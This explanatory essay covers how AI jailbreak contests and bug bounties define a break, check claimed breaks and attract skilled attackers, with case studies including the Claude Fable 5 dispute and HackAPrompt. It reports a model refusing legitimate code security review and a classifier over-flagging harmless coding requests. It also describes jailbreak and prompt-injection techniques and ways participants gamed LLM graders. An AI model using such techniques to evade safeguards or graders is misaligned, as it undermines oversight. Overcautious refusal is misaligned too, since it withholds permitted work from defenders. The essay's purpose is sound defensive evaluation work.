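Two organizers can give attackers the same access to the same defense, see the same attacks, and still disagree about whether anyone broke it. One may count a single wrong answer from the model as a break, while the other requires an attack that works on every item in a long list.

### From one mistake to every question

The easiest win condition for attackers is one clear mistake by the defense. Under the 2018 proposal on unrestricted adversarial examples, an attacker could have beaten a classifier with one image that it mislabeled with high confidence. A stricter condition sets a threshold, such as success on half the items. The strictest requires one strategy that works on every item.

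Suppose a contest has ten forbidden questions and allows one try at each. The table shows how three attacks would do.

| Attack | One answer is enough | At least five answers | All ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets question 4 and never any other | Break | No break | No break |
| Always gets nine questions and never the tenth | Break | Break | No break |
| Has a 60% chance on each question | Break, almost certainly | Break, 83% of the time | Break, 0.6% of the time |

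The strictest rule requires an attack to get an answer to every question, so an attack that gets nine answers fails just like one that gets none. An organizer could therefore make a weak defense look unbreakable by adding one question that the filter always catches.

The number of tries matters as much as the number of questions. If the third attack gets five tries at each question, its chance of getting any particular answer rises to 99%, and its chance of getting all ten rises from 0.6% to 90%. (This assumes that each try is independent. In practice, a filter that catches a prompt once will often catch it again.)

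Lenient conditions create a different problem because strong and weak defenses both fail them. Attackers broke all 22 models in Gray Swan's 2025 contest at least once, so a one-mistake rule would have given the most robust model the same result as the least robust.

A threshold can also apply to the quality of a single answer. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a bounty program for AI vulnerabilities that scores outputs on their technical content and accepts those that reach 70%. Anthropic's prototype bounty required all ten answers to meet a quality threshold for its top reward.

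The rules should also require that the model refuse the request when it contains no attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops AI tests, compares each plain request with an attacked version on eight models. If a model answers the plain request, the jailbreak has added nothing, and the organizer shouldn't pay for it.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used a strict condition in its bounties for biological safety. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000.

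These requirements exclude some attacks that could do harm. An attacker who leads the model toward an answer over 30 messages doesn't qualify, because no single prompt works from a clean chat. Neither does one who gets all ten answers but triggers a moderation alert on the last. OpenAI has a reasonable case for excluding the second attack, since it could investigate the alert and close the account, but the attacker would already have the answers.

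For the GPT-5.5 bounty in April 2026, OpenAI reduced the list from ten questions to five biology questions and kept the other conditions for the $25,000 prize. Other things being equal, a shorter list makes it easier to get every question answered. An attack with an 80% chance of success on each question would get all ten answers 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. Other things probably weren't equal, though, because OpenAI had also changed the model and may have chosen harder questions.

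The 2026 rules also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. Someone who got four answers out of five could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. In July, OpenAI doubled the main prize to $50,000 and kept partial awards discretionary.

An attacker might have a 5% chance of getting all five answers and a 50% chance of getting four. At $100 an hour, the original prize would justify 12.5 hours of work, and the doubled prize 25. The 50% chance of getting four answers adds no guaranteed payment. OpenAI could fix this cheaply by tying payment to the number of answers, as Anthropic did in its prototype bounty.

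### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

In February 2025, when Anthropic published the results of its prototype bounty, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed the bounty had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks for two main reasons. First, serious harm often takes several steps. If a weapon takes eight steps to make and a jailbreak explains five, the attacker still has to learn the other three elsewhere. Second, narrow jailbreaks are common. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. Every product would fail a contest that counted any narrow jailbreak as a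 defeat.

The argument about steps has two weaknesses. An attacker can combine several partial jailbreaks, and OpenAI recognized this in its 2025 rules by offering a prize for using more than one prompt. Some attackers also don't need help with all eight steps. A beginner might, but a trained chemist may be stuck on only one, so a jailbreak that explains that step would be enough.

It is weaker still in cybersecurity, where a single answer revealing an unknown flaw in widely used software could let a criminal attack thousands of organizations.

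Narrow jailbreaks are common, which is a good reason to reserve the largest prize for universal ones, but not to leave the rest out of the results. An organizer can report that the best attack got seven answers out of ten without declaring the defense broken. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of Anthropic's classifiers depended on counting partial successes like this.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

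In June 2026, a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak led to two commercial models going offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to block dangerous requests.

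According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and UK AISI, and repeated that nobody had found one.

However, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days, according to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the think tank CNAS. Whether that jailbreak was nearly universal depends on how many tasks a "universal" one has to cover. Anthropic used the word to mean unblocking "a wide range of cyber capabilities", without specifying a number. OpenAI's five questions are a narrower standard, but an attacker can tell when they have met it.

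Soon after Fable 5's release, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The article points out that persuading a model to stop refusing is different from defeating the separate classifier that blocks the most dangerous requests. Pliny could have done only the first, in which case both sides were judging the same event by different standards.

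Amazon's researchers separately got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12 it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Anthropic said that day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. The administration took the report more seriously. CNAS writes that officials called its source a "highly credible trusted partner" and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

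Personal relations may also have played a part. Axios quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the matter. Willison's collected posts on jailbreaking (2026) call the article the best available gossip on the subject.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the research paper at Anthropic's request and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* relays a podcast account in which she confirmed that the paper was Amazon's. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems, but when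 they asked it to "fix this code", it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the fixes.

Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at defense. She was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

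The government lifted them on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In July, Moussouris complained in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders were now sent to a weaker model whenever their ordinary work triggered the classifier.

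Amazon's finding meets a lenient win condition but not a strict one. Fable 5 refused a request, then did much the same work when researchers reworded the request, which fits the ordinary definition of a jailbreak. Nobody showed that the technique worked across a wide range of attacks, so it doesn't count as universal. If weaker models could produce the same output, it gave criminals little they didn't already have.

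Testing a prompt on planted or publicly known flaws can show that it gets past the safeguards. But if weaker models can find those flaws too, the test can't show how much of the stronger model's ability the prompt unlocks. The same request might have exposed a much more valuable flaw in different code. Anthropic says that the technique revealed no abilities unique to its strongest models. Testing that claim properly would require trying the technique on flaws that only those models can find.

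### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale replaces the choice between "broken" and "unbroken" with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
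| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even an expert | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

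Raters add the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while an attack example that is already common in tutorials gets CJS-0.

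Raters can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. They can also raise it when a narrow technique produces one very damaging result, such as the discovery of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This exception is consistent with much of Willison's point, since it allows a jailbreak with almost no breadth to receive a high rating.

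Because of the ban on lowering a level, a company can't calculate an embarrassing result and then explain it away, but it can still score the four axes generously in the first place.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating.

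If someone used a jailbreak today to get a model to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak would get CJS-0. The technique may be as broad and easy to use as it was in 2021, but those scores would no longer count.

Judging harm this way makes sense, because a criminal gains nothing from an answer that a free scanner already provides. It works less well for judging a defense, because in both cases the safeguards failed to stop a request they were supposed to block. A rater who looks only at the output may also miss what else the jailbreak can do, just as the tests on Amazon's finding did not show what the technique would have found in harder code.

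*CyberDualEval* (2026), an academic test of models' cybersecurity abilities, instead grades outputs on four levels, based on what an output lets someone do and how much work remains before they could cause harm. At the lowest level, the output only shows that a flaw exists, for example by making a program crash, and turning it into an attack would still take an expert. On this scale, a working Log4Shell exploit would presumably get the same score today as in 2021.

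A stable score suits a contest better because attackers want to know what a break will be worth before they start. If an organizer paid according to Anthropic's scale, an attacker could work on a jailbreak for a month and then lose the reward because another company released a better model. The organizer could prevent this by listing the tools available on opening day and measuring capability gain against that list throughout the contest.

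A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets full marks if it is public, so a bounty based on total score could pay more to someone who leaked the jailbreak before reporting it. The axis makes sense for deciding how quickly a developer should respond, but an organizer should leave it out when deciding what to pay.

### Who should set the scale?

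Based on Anthropic's account of its own tests, Amazon's exploit demonstration would have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0. That rating may well be right. But Anthropic proposed the scale while recovering from a shutdown over that finding, and it had an obvious interest in criteria that would have made the shutdown look unnecessary.

Adam Gleave has seen similar disagreements through his nonprofit FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers. He and his coauthors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, and have an incentive to play them down.

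*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility. It would prefer that an existing industry body take over, ideally OWASP, a security organization already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

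CNAS wants the US government to rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on models from different companies and judge its severity. This would have helped in June, when the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's claims about what other models could do. CNAS also proposes four axes for the rating. Three measure roughly the same things as Anthropic's, and the fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, though it matters a great deal for a model that can carry out an attack by itself.

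But a government can have its own motives. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns drove the June controls and pointed to the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic. The government also acted without an agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be. An outside body could control the written scale, while government testers, who can get access to several companies' models, do the measuring. Then neither a developer nor an official could change the criteria during a dispute.

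Even an independent scale would leave some decisions to the people who use it. Resilient Cyber draws this lesson from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. A CVSS score describes a flaw in isolation, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set deadlines for federal repairs, partly because it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Likewise, a jailbreak that may be a nuisance on a customer service chatbot could be a disaster on an agent that controls a company's servers.

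In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft. For now, an organizer who wants to use severity ratings has to choose a version, publish it before the contest opens and keep it fixed until the last claim is settled.

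## How is a claimed break checked?

Even when the win condition is carefully worded, a person or program has to decide whether each attack meets it. Organizers have used human judges, language models that grade the output, and programs that check for an exact event. Any of these can wrongly accept or reject an attack.

### Looking for an exact string

HackAPrompt, an online contest held in May and June 2023, used one of the simplest checks possible. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes ten challenges, each built on a language model with an ordinary task, such as translating the user's text into Spanish. In most of them, contestants had to make the model output the sentence "I have been PWNED", hacker slang for being beaten. In one, they had to extract a secret key from the model's instructions. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts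 for the contest.

The organizers chose a fixed sentence as the target output because a program can recognize it and it harms nobody. They reran every submitted prompt themselves, using settings that minimize variation in a model's answers. For the secret-key challenge, they inserted a new random key, so a prompt that worked for only one key was likely to fail.

Requiring an exact match leaves very little to argue about, but it also made contestants spend time on something no real attacker would care about. The model had to output "I have been PWNED" and nothing else, so the same sentence with a full stop didn't count. The winning team writes that on the ninth challenge, which decided the contest, many of its prompts produced the full stop, and the team then had to find a way to remove it. The third-placed team lists removing punctuation as a typical final step.

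Schulhoff and colleagues argue that exact output matters when an attacker wants a model to send a command to other software, because one wrong character can make the command fail. This is a good reason to require exact output when testing AI agents. On a chatbot, the requirement rejects attacks that could do just as much harm as the ones it accepts. It can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is, since a model that repeats a silly sentence may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

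A checking program can also contain mistakes. The winners' first solution to the ninth challenge padded the prompt until the model had almost no room left to write more after the required sentence. According to the second-placed team, the organizers had forgotten to set an output limit for ChatGPT, as they had for the other models, and this seems to have allowed such long prompts. The winners later found a much shorter solution without padding.

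Even an exact test can give different results when it is repeated. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that work only some of the time. When they reran successful prompts on an open model they could host themselves, almost 10% failed, all of them on the secret-key challenge. Those prompts revealed some random keys but not others. A prompt that works on 60% of keys has a 60% chance of passing a test with one key, but only an 8% chance of working on five keys in a row. An organizer should therefore state in advance how many runs a claim will get and how many must succeed. The reruns also have to use the same version of the model, because prompts that had beaten ChatGPT during the contest did poorly against a later version.

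### Asking people to agree

Often a claimed break can't be checked by looking for an exact event. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a challenge in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles and attackers could submit any image. The organizers planned to have people judge the images, because if a program could reliably tell whether a strange picture showed a bird, the defenders could have entered that program as their classifier.

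At least three labelers would say whether each image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. They were to answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other labeler would disagree. The object also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large. If any labeler had a doubt, the image would be rejected. The organizers would publish every image with each labeler's ID number and answers.

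A defender could appeal to a review board, which could ask more labelers or decide for itself. Attackers could appeal only in exceptional cases, because Brown and colleagues expected that attackers could usually try again with a similar image.

Requiring all three labelers to agree rejects many valid attacks. Suppose each labeler wrongly rejects 5% of clear images, independently of the others. All three then accept a clear image about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about 14% of valid attacks fail. The table compares this rule with two other voting rules, assuming also that each labeler wrongly accepts 20% of ambiguous images.

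| Rule | Clear images rejected | Ambiguous images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 14% | 0.8% |
| All five must agree | 23% | 0.03% |
| Two out of three is enough | 0.7% | 10% |

The 5% figure is illustrative but plausible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders, used hired labelers to decide whether chatbot outputs were harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labeling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions.

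A majority vote among the three labelers would reject far fewer valid attacks than a unanimous vote, but in this contest a single accepted image was enough to break a defense. A team could submit up to ten images a day, or 900 in the 90 days that a defense had to survive. If all 900 were ambiguous, a majority vote would accept about 94 of them. Even a unanimous vote would accept about seven, so defenders needed a way to appeal.

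An attacker whose valid image is rejected can try again. If the two rejections are independent, the chance of both is only 2%. In practice they are probably related, because an image strange enough to fool a good classifier may make every labeler hesitate. To guard against this, Brown and colleagues planned for the review board to re-examine every submitted image before paying a winning defender, and to confirm that the images the labelers had rejected were invalid. Otherwise a defender whose defense had already been broken could have collected half the prize pool.

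### A panel at DEF CON

Deciding whether a language model has behaved badly is much harder than telling birds from bicycles. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel tried to do this at DEF CON in August 2024. Participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was protected by a separate filter called WildGuard. They had to show that the system didn't live up to its published documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with claims it couldn't meet.

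Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and a panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. The panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation. To save time, it made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. It sent most reports back at the first stage.

Most participants reported a single prompt that had produced something harmful, but the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. One harmful request getting through doesn't contradict a documented claim that a filter stops 95% of them, but 30 failures in 100 attempts would. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so the panel could see whether someone's ten failures came from 12 attempts or from 1,000. Spot checks showed that the arguments in several reports didn't match the reports' own data.

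The organizers had told participants little about what a good report looked like, and the panel changed the payments twice on the first day. It first began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so that evening the panel stopped paying $50 for them.

The original standard frustrated one security engineer, as did the panel's later decision to withdraw the $50 payments. He eventually won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and his total of $2,350 was nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They may be right that both changes improved the reports, but anyone who had spent the first day preparing jailbreaks for the second day had reason to feel cheated. An organizer could get the same benefit by announcing two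 levels of payment at the start and limiting how many of the smaller payments each person can collect.

While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the defense wasn't set up as expected. The system was supposed to refuse every request that WildGuard detected as harmful, but it instead sent those requests back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. Participants didn't know this, and many of their reports reflected that weakness.

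Other reports exposed gaps in the documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The organizers' documentation could be read as supporting that use, although another document that participants hadn't seen ruled it out. The panel accepted the point and changed the documentation. That was a reasonable way to correct a misleading claim, but the model still gave legal advice. A contest's results should show whether a report led to a change in the system or only to narrower claims about it.

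Human judges also need the right expertise. The panel, which had legal experts available, had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous and whether an answer would be harmful in one country but acceptable in another. Most participants were hackers who sent in similar kinds of attack, but McGregor and colleagues expect a wider public to send much more varied reports. AI-written submissions will add to the work.

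### Grading with a language model

A language model can grade thousands of outputs. Anthropic used one in its classifier bounties, as Sharma and colleagues describe. They first had a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question. A language model then used those answers to write a rubric, a list of specific points that a detailed answer would contain. The grader gave an attacker's output a point for each item it found and compared the total with the unguarded model's average.

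Cunningham and colleagues used the same method in 2026 and kept the prototype bounty's pass mark of 50% of the unguarded model's score. A pass mark gives people little reason to improve an answer once it passes, so in later rounds answers that reached 75% increased the reward.

The choice of threshold can change the result considerably. Of the 113 reports submitted in the prototype bounty, nine answered more than six of the ten questions at the 50% threshold. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

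This kind of rubric measures how closely an output resembles the unguarded model's answer. It can't show that the instructions would work, and if the unguarded model makes a mistake, attackers may earn points for repeating it.

Participants also found ways to score points without getting much dangerous help. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless and got general information that overlapped with the rubric. Others got the model to write very long answers, which covered more rubric items. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. When they ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced a passing answer. They think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filter.

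In later automated tests, Anthropic added more checks. One model translated coded outputs into plain English, another looked for refusals, and a final grader had to confirm that the output answered the original question.

One report in the prototype bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count this as a defeat of the classifiers, which had correctly detected the harmful text. That is fair if the contest tests the classification method, but a customer who buys the whole system would consider it broken. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks and that even a perfect classifier can't make up for them. Organizers should state in the rules whether such errors count,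 and should pay for reports of them either way, since they need to know about them.

### How often are model graders wrong?

After its 2025 public demo, Anthropic checked the grader it had used. The grader was a version of Claude that compared each output with one from an unguarded model and decided whether the two shared enough detail. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. About 1% of the refusals on that question would have passed if Anthropic had decoded the outputs first and used a grader trained not to refuse. A rerun would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

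These errors probably did little damage. Most participants who got a refusal ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. But unlimited reruns also make it more likely that an inadequate answer will pass. If a grader wrongly passes one inadequate answer in 100, someone who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

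A rerun also can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time. Finding such mistakes requires comparing the grader's decisions with human ones, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did on a large scale. The researchers attacked four open models with five standard methods, used one automated grader to pick out apparently harmful outputs, and had people label 6,642 of these. People considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful.

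The researchers then tested four other graders on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Overall accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%, when a coin flip would get 50%. Earlier studies had found that graders agreed with people much more often, but the attacks in this audit had produced odd, garbled or evasive text unlike the examples developers usually test graders on.

The audit makes graders look worse than they would on ordinary outputs because it left out everything the first grader had marked as safe, including plain refusals that any grader can recognize. It is still the right test for a contest, where attackers submit only outputs that already look like successes. The audit may even be too generous to the graders, because its labelers counted an output as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work.

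Using several graders doesn't solve the problem. The audit found types of request on which the graders agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When all the other graders misjudged an output, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time. Graders trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so they can't correct each other as well as three human labelers with unrelated doubts can.

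False positives can also rank attacks in the wrong order. One method in the audit generated up to 10,000 outputs per question and counted a success if the grader flagged any of them, which created thousands of chances for a false positive. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate under the grader, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed.

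One recommendation is to collect several flagged outputs for each question rather than stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged outputs are genuine and the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one is real rises from 22% with one output to 71% with five and 92% with ten. A contest can do better by having people read every output that would earn money. The prototype bounty produced only 113 reports in two months, few enough for an expert to read them all. A model grader is most useful for giving participants quick feedback and filtering out obvious failures.

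### What a visible grader teaches attackers

Participants in Anthropic's demo could use the grader to check whether an answer was good, which was much faster and safer than trying out a chatbot's recipe, as a real criminal would have to. Anthropic points out that this made its system easier to break than it would be in real life. In the prototype bounty, participants learned which of their answers had passed before their one retry, but not the scores.

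An organizer who wants a cautious estimate of a defense's strength may accept that quick feedback gives attackers an advantage, but that feedback also helps them attack the grader. An attacker who learns that a longer answer passes will make the next one longer, whether or not it contains anything more dangerous. Automated attacks can have the same problem. One method in the audit used a grader's verdicts to improve its prompts, but people didn't rate its later outputs as consistently more harmful than its earlier ones.

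Hiding the standard altogether would waste participants' time, as the DEF CON panel found. In their later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues compromised by replacing four of their eight questions and giving participants the previous questions and rubrics for practice. They report that letting participants see what a good answer looked like improved the submissions.

An organizer could use separate graders for practice and for the final decision. Participants would get unlimited feedback from the practice grader, but a person would judge the final submission against a private rubric. The written win condition would still be public. If many attacks pass the practice grader but fail the final review, the organizer has probably found a weakness in the practice grader rather than in the defense.

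### Who should judge when the defender pays?

A company that runs a contest on its own product benefits from rejecting a valid break, because it keeps the prize money and can go on describing the defense as unbroken. Its staff may also sincerely believe that an attack they failed to anticipate doesn't count.

In Anthropic's demo, company staff decided which jailbreaks were universal. They called one borderline because the entrant had fed the model parts of the answer to the last question and made substantial changes for some of the others. Those reasons are sensible, but the decision determined whether Anthropic announced one universal jailbreak or two, and outsiders couldn't check it because the outputs concerned chemical weapons. Anthropic paid out more than it had promised, so it evidently wasn't trying to save money. A large company is probably more tempted to protect its reputation,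 as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 suggests.

The DEF CON judges came from the Allen Institute and a partner organization, both of which worked on OLMo's safety. To balance this, volunteers took the participants' side, discussed reports with the judges and helped participants fix problems in their reports. This seems to have worked fairly well, although the published account comes largely from the judges.

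Brown and colleagues planned stricter rules for their review board. Members couldn't win prizes, and they had to withdraw from decisions about recent coauthors, colleagues, advisers and students. If the board overruled the labelers, it had to explain why in public. The board had to be independent of the defenders because the proposal also let a team stake its own money on its defense and recover the money if nobody broke the defense. Such a team would have had a financial interest in appealing against every successful attack.

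A company can reduce its conflict of interest by giving the prize money to a third party before the contest opens and agreeing not to take back any that goes unclaimed, so that rejecting a claim saves it no money. It can also decide whether to pay separately from what to report, as Anthropic in effect did when it paid for jailbreaks that it didn't consider universal. An organizer should lean toward paying for doubtful breaks, because the prize is a known expense and rejecting a real break may leave people relying on a defense that doesn't work.

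The company's own experts will usually have to help check claims, because they know the system best and can tell a broken classifier from a software error. But they shouldn't have the final say. An outside judge should see every rejected claim and its logs, and be free to publish how many rejections they disagreed with. When the outputs are too dangerous to share widely, that judge could be a government testing team such as UK AISI or CAISI, which already handle this kind of material.

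## What draws skilled attackers, and what keeps them away?

An organizer who wrongly rejects a break may also lose the attacker, who can enter other contests. Bug bounty hunters complain more about how companies handle their reports than about anything else, including how hard it is to find bugs.

### What bug hunters say

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 hunters to list what affects their decision to take part, asked 159 to rate the 54 factors that emerged, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a "worth" for each factor. If two factors have worths of *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that a hunter rates the first above the second is

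*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The table gives some of the results. Worths are comparable only within a column.

| Benefit | Worth | Challenge | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing replies | 0.130 |
| Learning | 0.170 | Disappointing decisions on reports | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 | Bugs that someone else has already reported | 0.078 |
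| Reputation | 0.048 | Limits on publishing | 0.041 |
| Gifts such as clothing | 0.013 | Legal threats | 0.028 |

By this formula, money beats reputation 80% of the time but beats learning only 53% of the time.

Sridhar and Ng concluded from bug bounty records that money isn't the main motive for most hackers. That doesn't necessarily conflict with hunters ranking money first, since they could do so and still not work much harder for 10% more money. Eight of Akgul and colleagues' 24 interviewees also said something else mattered more to them than money.

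Sixteen interviewees had disagreed with a company's evaluation of a bug, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. Two said they sometimes don't report a possible bug because they expect an argument about whether it is in scope. Akgul and colleagues recommend hiring more staff to answer reports or, if that costs too much, sending hunters frequent updates. Either would be a small expense for a contest that offers tens of thousands of dollars in prizes.

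Legal threats and limits on publishing rank low, but the survey probably understates both. Most of the 159 raters seem to have come from a group of 586 hunters the researchers contacted for having recently published a bug report. People who avoid bounties because they fear a lawsuit or couldn't publish would rarely appear in such a sample. Of the 24 interviewees, 16 said a bounty without a promise of legal protection is risky, and six wouldn't consider one.

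The survey also covers people who look for ordinary software bugs. Many of the people who break machine learning defenses are academics, whose careers depend on publishing, so they probably object to confidentiality more than bug hunters do.

### A few people find the most useful attacks

Bug hunting income is uneven. Of the 115 raters who reported their bounty income, 12 earned at least $75,000 a year and 90 earned less than $30,000.

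Success in break-it challenges is also spread unevenly among participants. Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's public demo passed every level. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking AI agents with prompt injections. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results.

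Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three of the contest's 41 scenarios, and found five. Four of the groups each came entirely from one person, a different one each time. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. If its inventor had not taken part, the organizers might have missed the weakness it exploited, although the researchers note that participants may have been drawing on techniques they all knew.

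Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, were also the most widely useful. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, the ones that had broken Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

An organizer has to avoid putting off the few people who could break the defense. Suppose there are only five such people in the world, and each has an independent 50% chance of entering. The chance that at least one enters is 97%. If an unattractive rule cuts each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one enters falls to 67%. A thousand extra beginners wouldn't make up for this, because none of them could break the defense.

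### Training new attackers

Gray Swan has tried to attract more attackers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the company reopened its contest site with a $300,000 prompt-injection challenge. The prize money was more than seven times that of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the challenge.

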